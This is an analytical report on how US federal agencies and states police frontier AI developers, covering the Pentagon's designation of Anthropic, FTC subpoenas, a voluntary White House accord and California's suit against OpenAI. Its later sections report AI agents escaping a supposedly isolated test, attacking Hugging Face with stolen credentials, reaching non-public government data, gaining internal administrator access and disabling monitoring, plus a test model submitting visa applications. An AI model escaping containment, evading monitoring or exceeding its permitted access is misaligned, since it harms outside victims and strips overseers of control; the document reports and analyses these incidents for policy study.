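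Ball worries more about industries that AI threatens. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press a single AI regulator to slow the technology down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check an AI system's work. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. Dickinson adds that an agency which cannot pursue every violation has to choose among them, and may target its political enemies. Firms would then find the threat of punishment credible, but would avoid punishment by pleasing the government rather than by obeying the rules.

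Ball, who later advised the White House on AI for several months in 2025, proposes letting developers submit to supervision by competing private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. His plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which it would need if the bodies competed for developers as Europe's national authorities competed for carmakers. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study warned that companies can capture private auditors as well as public officials.

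### Weak rules and unenforced rules

A developer that persuades legislators to drop a rule cannot be punished for breaking it. If the rule survives, a developer that breaks it escapes punishment only if nobody detects the breach or the enforcer does not act on it. The testers' reliance on developers is relevant to whether breaches are detected, but the two capture studies offer very little evidence on whether an enforcer would be reluctant to act.

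When Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews, no general-purpose AI rules were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the experts drew on examples from other technologies. One recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race, and said that such rule-breaking had sometimes gone on for about ten years. The expert blamed enforcers who did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to stop it. Money and training might fix those problems, which are distinct from regulatory capture and from the state's dependence on the industry.

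Birhane and colleagues think the many reports of law-breaking in their sample cast doubt on enforcement. They may be right, but some of those reports probably exist because an authority accused the company.

Another expert in Wei and colleagues' study feared that AI companies would copy Uber, which ran its taxi service in defiance of local rules until cities felt they had to legalise it. A company can follow this strategy without influencing the regulator, as long as it wins enough users before the regulator acts, because enforcing the rule would then harm those users too.

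## The US federal government as customer, promoter and enforcer in AI

The United States government buys AI models, helps their developers expand, and can punish those developers under general laws on procurement, exports and consumer protection. Congress has not passed a law on how developers must test or secure frontier models. When federal agencies acted against developers in 2026, they used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

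### What Washington gives and what it needs

Very little federal support for frontier developers is direct subsidy. They have received nothing comparable to the $39 billion in grants that the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided for chip factories, or to the government's 2025 purchase of about 10% of Intel with money it had promised the company. But they do benefit from favourable policy. A tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which helps anyone filling data centres with chips, and an executive order the same month sped up federal permits for data centres.

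The government also buys from the developers, though on a modest scale. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so it was worth an average of at most $100 million a year. BP's military fuel contracts in fiscal 2009 were worth 22 times that annual figure.

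The Pentagon needed the models more than these sums suggest. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Claude was the first frontier model that the government approved for classified networks, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). A new supplier could not quickly replace Anthropic, because classified work requires a security clearance, and Anthropic's had taken 18 months of vetting.

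The government also relies on the industry for economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates what the country would have lost without AI, since much of the equipment is imported and some of the money would have gone into other investments. But in November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession.

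Earlier the same month, Sacks had ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. He reasoned that the country had at least five frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. His two statements are compatible because a government can depend heavily on an industry without depending much on any one firm, as long as the firms can replace each other.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

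The Pentagon's terms of use for Claude already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete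 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also mentioned the option of forcing Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs.

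The two threats implied opposite views of the company. A supplier that might sabotage military systems should be removed from them, whereas the Defense Production Act is for suppliers the country cannot do without.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with the company. But according to Mayer Brown, his formal letters of 3 March covered only Pentagon procurement and left contractors free to use Claude in their commercial work. The government had never before applied this designation to an American company.

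Anthropic had refused a contract term because it wanted tighter limits on its product than the customer did, and none of this punished it for breaking a safety rule. A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can usually buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million. The company told a court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Most of the designation's force therefore came from its effect on other customers.

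The dispute is still useful evidence about credible sanctions, because Hegseth made a severe threat against a supplier his own department relied on and then carried it out. The Pentagon could expect other developers to take over the work, which reduced the collateral damage. It was also about to ask every AI supplier to accept the same clause, so it had a strong reason to show them what happened to one that refused. BP was safer before 2010, when the Pentagon was the main obstacle to excluding it.

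### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had made two designations under separate laws, which send challenges to different courts. On 9 March Anthropic sued over the first in a federal trial court in San Francisco and asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the second.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
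| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | No stay of the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Cause of the designation, in the court's view | Anthropic's criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction | Exclusion in force, request for rehearing pending |

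Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a temporary injunction on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her order did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic (Lin (2026)). Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who had negotiated with Amodei, called the decision "a disgrace".

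Lin went further in her final judgment in August, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, had denied it a hearing before imposing the ban and had misapplied the statute. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the idea that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. In court, the government backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

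The Pentagon's conduct also counted against it. Immediately after the ban, it kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Even in August, the government was discussing several sensitive uses of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin thought officials who truly feared sabotage would not have done this. But she did not accept all of Anthropic's claims, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

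The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, with the United States at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. They said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

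The September ruling rested mostly on the wording of the 2018 act. Because the act covers risks from "any person", the majority held that Hegseth did not need to show hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court did not reject Lin's reading of the other statute. The court also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the notice the act requires, but called this a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act required malicious intent too. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

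The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, but each may have identified part of the reason. The Pentagon's ultimatum was about a contract clause, and Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by accepting the clause, however much it had criticised the government. But the clause cannot explain why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work. That part of the ban looks like an attempt to hurt the company, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower order that did not include it.

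On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

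The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its contracts. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer instructs them to in writing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the exclusion as active, so some may drop Claude before then.

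### The Pentagon's case

The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses of its technology. A commander who plans an operation around an AI model needs to know that it will do what he asks. Nobody can fully inspect a model to predict how it will respond, so the military has to trust the company that trained it. If the company holds strong views about which operations are acceptable, it might train those views into the model without telling the military.

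The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had some evidence for this fear. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

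The refusals are weak evidence. They happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The military's version had fewer restrictions. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the San Francisco record suggests that the agency thought the refusals were deliberate.

Contractors build Claude into software that they sell to the military, so the Pentagon could cancel its own contract and still depend on the model without knowing it. This gives the Pentagon a better answer to Lin's remark that it could simply stop using Claude. The risk of hidden dependence justifies keeping Claude out of military systems, but not cutting Anthropic off from a contractor's other business.

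The Pentagon has also bought AI from OpenAI, which says it imposes similar limits. In July 2026 OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts did not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contracts may be looser than OpenAI's summary, or may let the Pentagon decide what the limits mean. But if the summary is accurate, the limits alone can't explain why the Pentagon treated Anthropic so harshly.

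### The June export-control order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two new models. The order concerned a disputed security flaw and has since ended.

Commerce's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It can do this by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2022 and 2025. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. A developer with customers in many countries and foreign engineers on its staff may therefore find it easier to withdraw a model than to work out who is still allowed to use it. This would help explain why an order about exports had such a large effect.

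Like the FAA's limit on Boeing's production, an export order needs no trial and leaves the rest of the company's business running. But the FAA agreed on measures of progress with Boeing, and export law does not require Commerce to do the same with a developer. An export order is also poorly suited to a security flaw, which may endanger customers at home as much as those abroad.

A developer has few ways to contest such an order. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. In its case against the Pentagon, Anthropic obtained the government's internal record and showed how little evidence it contained. A company that thought Commerce had exaggerated a flaw would find it much harder to do the same. The limits on review make an export order very credible, since officials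 can impose it quickly with little risk of losing in court. They also remove a check on poorly justified orders.

### Subpoenas for safety records

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into developers that summer. On 15 October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

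A subpoena is a demand for information, and the two companies may not have broken any law the FTC enforces. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertised safeguards it did not have might be guilty of deception, but the commission would find it harder to pursue one that described its safeguards honestly and still lost control of an agent.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It typically obtains an order that binds the company for many years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. A 2012 privacy settlement put Facebook under such an order, and in 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating it. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but the FTC could take the severe step only because Facebook was already under an order, and it did so seven years after the settlement.

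The subpoenas do address a weakness in federal oversight, which otherwise relies on developers to cooperate. Even the tests that the National Security Agency runs under an executive order of June 2026 are voluntary. Because the FTC can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, it can obtain records of incidents involving a model that nobody outside the company has used, if the company kept the records.

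### A voluntary accord and a task force to lead the world

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord. The companies promised to set up teams to monitor their models' abilities with strong internal controls, work with outside auditors and form an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

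In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said that its job is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in "super intelligence", and that it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

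*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force's first official meeting, on 15 October. The Force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate fixes, but did not say what they would do to a company that ignored the warning.

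Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is one of the Force's four leaders. He oversees an inquiry that could lead to action against two developers, and he also helps run a body that is supposed to keep American developers ahead. This gives him a dual mandate that the FTC's statute does not give the agency. He might use his position to make the Force take incidents more seriously. He also has reason to consider the president's wishes, since Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, three months before he dismissed Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

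Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is another of the Force's leaders. His task is to build a system through which developers will warn the government early about hacks and other incidents. Anthropic would therefore be reporting its failures to the official who argued that it could not be trusted. Other developers may also hesitate to report. Companies are more likely to disclose incidents promptly if they expect a proportionate response, and Michael's part in the Pentagon dispute gives them little reason to expect one.

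On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported the dates they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for putting controls in place, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
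- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review whether it is complying with the accord.

The accord's deadlines let outsiders check some of its general promises. On 1 January, for example, anyone can ask whether a company has named an auditor. The auditor's quality will be harder to judge because each company hires its own, much as Boeing chose its own compliance consultant in 2025. The White House did not announce a penalty for missing a deadline.

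The accord's voluntary promises might still become enforceable indirectly. If a developer falsely announces that it has installed certain controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. But this would penalise the developer for the false statement rather than for lacking the controls, so a developer could protect itself by promising less. The FTC would also decide whether to bring such a case, and its chairman helps to run the Force.

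### A second task force, in the Justice Department

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. The memorandum that created it, dated 13 October, says that American leadership in AI must be "safeguarded against compromise", according to the National Law Review. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance efforts, and advise on proposals that "promote SI innovation without burdensome regulation". It absorbs a group that the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws.

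The memorandum mostly targets people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, international criminals and fraudsters. It also mentions companies that engage in "other unlawful conduct", which could include a developer. A prosecutor who wanted to charge a developer would be working within a programme that treats developers mainly as assets to protect.

The memorandum also directs prosecutors to notify the task force, on request, before they open an investigation, file charges or settle a case involving AI. They do not appear to need its approval. The National Law Review still expects the arrangement to slow investigations and give defence lawyers another office to lobby. Early notice would also let senior officials intervene in a case against a developer much earlier than Holder did in the HSBC case. Coordination also has legitimate uses, such as stopping two offices from pursuing the same company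 over the same conduct.

### Did dependence make Washington lenient?

By early December 2026 no federal agency had announced a penalty for OpenAI or Anthropic over the attacks by their agents. Dependence on AI is one possible reason. Trump has made American leadership the aim of both task forces, and binding safety rules might slow the investment that much of the country's growth depends on.

The lack of a penalty so far is weak evidence of leniency, because there are other explanations for it. The main federal law against hacking applies to someone who accesses a computer intentionally, and prosecutors would struggle to show that a company intended what its agents did without instructions. Investigations are also slow. The FTC took 16 months from opening its Facebook inquiry to reach the settlement with the $5 billion penalty, and its inquiry into the developers had been running for about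 half a year at most. The government's choice of a voluntary accord is stronger evidence of leniency, because nothing prevented the administration from asking Congress for binding rules.

The Pentagon treated Anthropic harshly over a contract dispute, though the company had broken no law. The government may be reluctant to regulate the whole industry but willing to treat a single company harshly because it depends on the industry more than on any one developer. Rules that bound every developer could slow all of them at once, and no other American companies could make up the difference. Banning one developer is less disruptive because its rivals can do most of the same work.

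Hegseth wanted a contract clause, and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". These motives, rather than dependence, caused the harshness, though having several suppliers made it easier to act on them. Even then, the Pentagon needed Claude enough to require Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and the government's later interest in Mythos suggests that a complete break would harm it. If one developer moved well ahead of the others, Washington might have to treat it more like Boeing.

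Severity of this kind does little to make developers safer. A firm obeys a rule to reduce its chance of punishment, so it matters how likely punishment is for a firm that has done nothing wrong. Let r be the chance that a firm which obeys the rules is punished anyway, and let p × q now stand for the whole chance that a firm which breaks them is punished. The earlier condition for compliance becomes

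(p × q − r) × S ≥ g.

In the earlier example of a growth cap, the firm gained $100 million from a breach, the cap cost it $500 million, and p × q was 0.3. If obedient firms are never punished, a breach has an expected cost of $150 million and the firm complies. If r, the chance that an obedient firm is punished anyway, is 0.15, obeying the rules removes only half the risk. A breach then adds $75 million to the firm's expected losses, which is less than it gains, even though the government punishes offenders as often as before. The figures are invented, but they show how a government can frighten companies without giving them enough reason to follow its rules.

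The designation could even discourage caution. Anthropic suffered for refusing to sell Claude for uses it considered unsafe, and other developers will take that into account when deciding whether to set their own limits. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier for such a refusal without showing that the supplier had any hostile intent.

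## US states against AI developers

On 16 November 2026, while the federal inquiry into AI developers was still gathering documents, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents. Reuters reported that California was the first state to sue over the attacks. This is surprising because California gains more from the AI industry than any other state, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Alabama or Iowa could have sued with much less risk to its own economy.

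### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security test on two of its models, using them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

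OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out dangerous cyber tasks. Several states objected to this in a letter to the company on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), but government testing bodies also ask for models without safeguards. The states' stronger complaint was that, with the filters off, only the isolation of the test and the people watching it could prevent harm, and OpenAI had not confirmed that the environment was isolated. The company later admitted that it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

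### California's case

California Attorney General Bonta makes two claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

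The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The outcome of this claim is harder to predict, because courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond its origins in land disputes. A California appeals court applied it to makers of lead paint in 2017, but an Orange County judge refused to apply it to makers of opioid painkillers in 2021.

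Neither claim requires Bonta to prove that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone, whereas a federal prosecutor using the main hacking law would have to show intent.

The most damaging figure in the complaint came from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar, but the complaint describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. In one incident, agents allegedly reached non-public data on Australian government websites. In another, they allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

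Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. His office subpoenaed the company in September, and the complaint describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). In Bonta's view, OpenAI left out most of what he had asked for. The suit may be a better way to get it, because a judge can order a defendant to hand over records and make its staff testify. Detection is the weak point in enforcement against AI developers, and a lawsuit can improve it even if the state never wins a large penalty.

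OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its agents had done and would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI is partly right about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems broke into places they should not have. But other firms' failures do not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public. Bonta had said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If he never acts on similar conduct by other developers, they will see the case mostly as OpenAI's bad luck in being investigated first.

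The suit may also discourage the transparency that OpenAI mentioned. Bonta's evidence includes the company's own publications, such as its October report that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, and a developer that sees its disclosures quoted in a complaint may publish less next time. Bonta would presumably answer that he is suing over the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did, and that a company that publishes nothing can still expect a subpoena.

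### What California stood to lose

An August report found that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The newspaper describes the total as about 90% of all American venture capital, but also as three times more than every other state combined. These cannot both be right, since 90% would be nine times as much as the rest, but either way California received most of the money. Budget projections credited the funding with helping to turn a multi-billion-dollar deficit into a multi-billion-dollar surplus.

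California collects revenue from venture capital mostly through income tax on the salaries and share sales of the people it enriches, and doesn't tax the investment when it arrives. A fall in the value of AI companies would therefore hurt the state budget quickly, even if nobody lost a job.

California, unlike the federal government, could also lose OpenAI to another state. If the company moved to Texas, California would lose much of the tax its staff pay. OpenAI can therefore harm the state without failing, by leaving or by expanding elsewhere. Bonta already had some protection against this. He supervises charities in California, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, so the company needed him not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. In return it promised, among other things, to stay in the state. Leaving would not end the lawsuit, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers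 companies based elsewhere that do business with Californians.

### Why the attorney general could sue anyway

Californians elect their attorney general separately from their governor, and the governor cannot dismiss him or order him to drop a case. The governor has to balance the budget and is blamed if employers leave. The attorney general is judged more on whom he takes to court, and the AI industry was unpopular with voters in 2026.

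The governor's record on AI suggests that this division matters, because he can veto a bill but not a lawsuit under an existing statute. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training a model for a first violation that caused serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risk of their uses, a reason unrelated to the state's dependence on the industry.

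Existing law was therefore Bonta's second advantage. In January 2025 he published guidance stating that California's consumer-protection laws already applied to companies that develop AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Legal Advisories on the Application of California Law*. He said then that the state was "not the wild west", and he repeated the phrase in the title of the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit. OpenAI had 22 months' notice of his position. Despite the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, he carried out the threat at least as far as filing a case, probably because the decision did not belong to the officials who would have to deal with a budget shortfall.

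Suing also put little of California's revenue at immediate risk, because the complaint does not ask a court to close OpenAI or stop it from selling ChatGPT. Bonta will face a harder decision if he wins or if OpenAI offers to settle. Holder and the prosecutors in Boeing's case both softened their demands at that stage.

### How much OpenAI might have to pay

California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls. If each of 80 incidents is one violation by both of them, the total is

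80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI was worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. A penalty of $400,000 would be less than a millionth of the company's value.

A court has to decide what counts as a violation, and the total could be far larger if the court counted misleading communications or deceived consumers instead of incidents. The last two violation counts in the table are invented.

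| What the court counts | Violations | Total from two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents OpenAI had made public | 27 | $135,000 |
| Incidents it admitted to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| Misleading communications | 10,000 | $50 million |
| Californian users who were misled | 10 million | $50 billion |

California courts have sometimes counted a large number of violations in a single case. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had charged $1,250, half the maximum, for each of more than 240,000 deceptive communications. But that case concerned leaflets and advertisements the company had sent out in bulk. OpenAI made its statements about testing to everyone at once, and Bonta may find it hard to show how many people read them. California judges must also consider how serious and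 persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant can afford. A penalty of $50 billion is therefore very unlikely. The complaint also treats the foundation and the company as one, so the state may have to prove that both are responsible before it can double the amount.

The orders that Bonta has requested may matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents, test them in secure environments, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a judge forbade risky tests until OpenAI had shown that it could contain them, the order would work much like the FAA's limit on Boeing's production. It would delay the company's next models, which could cost it more than a fine, and OpenAI could end the delay by fixing the problem.

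Such an order would be harder to supervise than a production limit. FAA inspectors can count aircraft and examine an assembly line, but a judge has no staff who can tell whether a test environment is secure, so the court would need an independent expert with access to OpenAI's systems. The fines for disobedience are also small. Intentionally violating an order under the Unfair Competition Law costs up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing misconduct counts as one violation, so the maximum is about $2.2 million a year. OpenAI would have more reason to fear being held in contempt of court.

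### Other suits against developers

States with much less at stake than California pressed OpenAI before it did. In August the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack. Later that month Alabama issued its own subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The attorneys general of Iowa, Pennsylvania and Alabama are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so OpenAI cannot easily escape the pressure by winning over one party.

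Florida had already sued in June over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The complaint has ten counts and also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. A judgment against Altman personally would do even less collateral harm than one against the company. Florida has also asked the court to bar new OpenAI models that lack outside oversight. This would restrain the company more than anything California is known to have requested, but OpenAI could comply by accepting an overseer.

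In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. Arizona has opened a criminal inquiry, which could lead to a heavier sanction, but a conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack at the end of September, seven weeks before Bonta did, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In November several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in San Francisco. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reported that the nonprofits are using the same law on unfair business practices to ask the court to stop these companies from developing more advanced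 models.

These nonprofits' budgets don't depend on AI, so they have no financial reason to hold back. But unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by allowing an organisation to count staff time it had diverted to dealing with the practice. Even if the nonprofits can show such a loss, they are asking one judge to halt the leading developers at once, with no equivalent companies left to take over the work. The harm to others would be enormous, so the companies probably think this order much less likely than one about secure testing.

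### State laws written for frontier AI

California also has a law specifically for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

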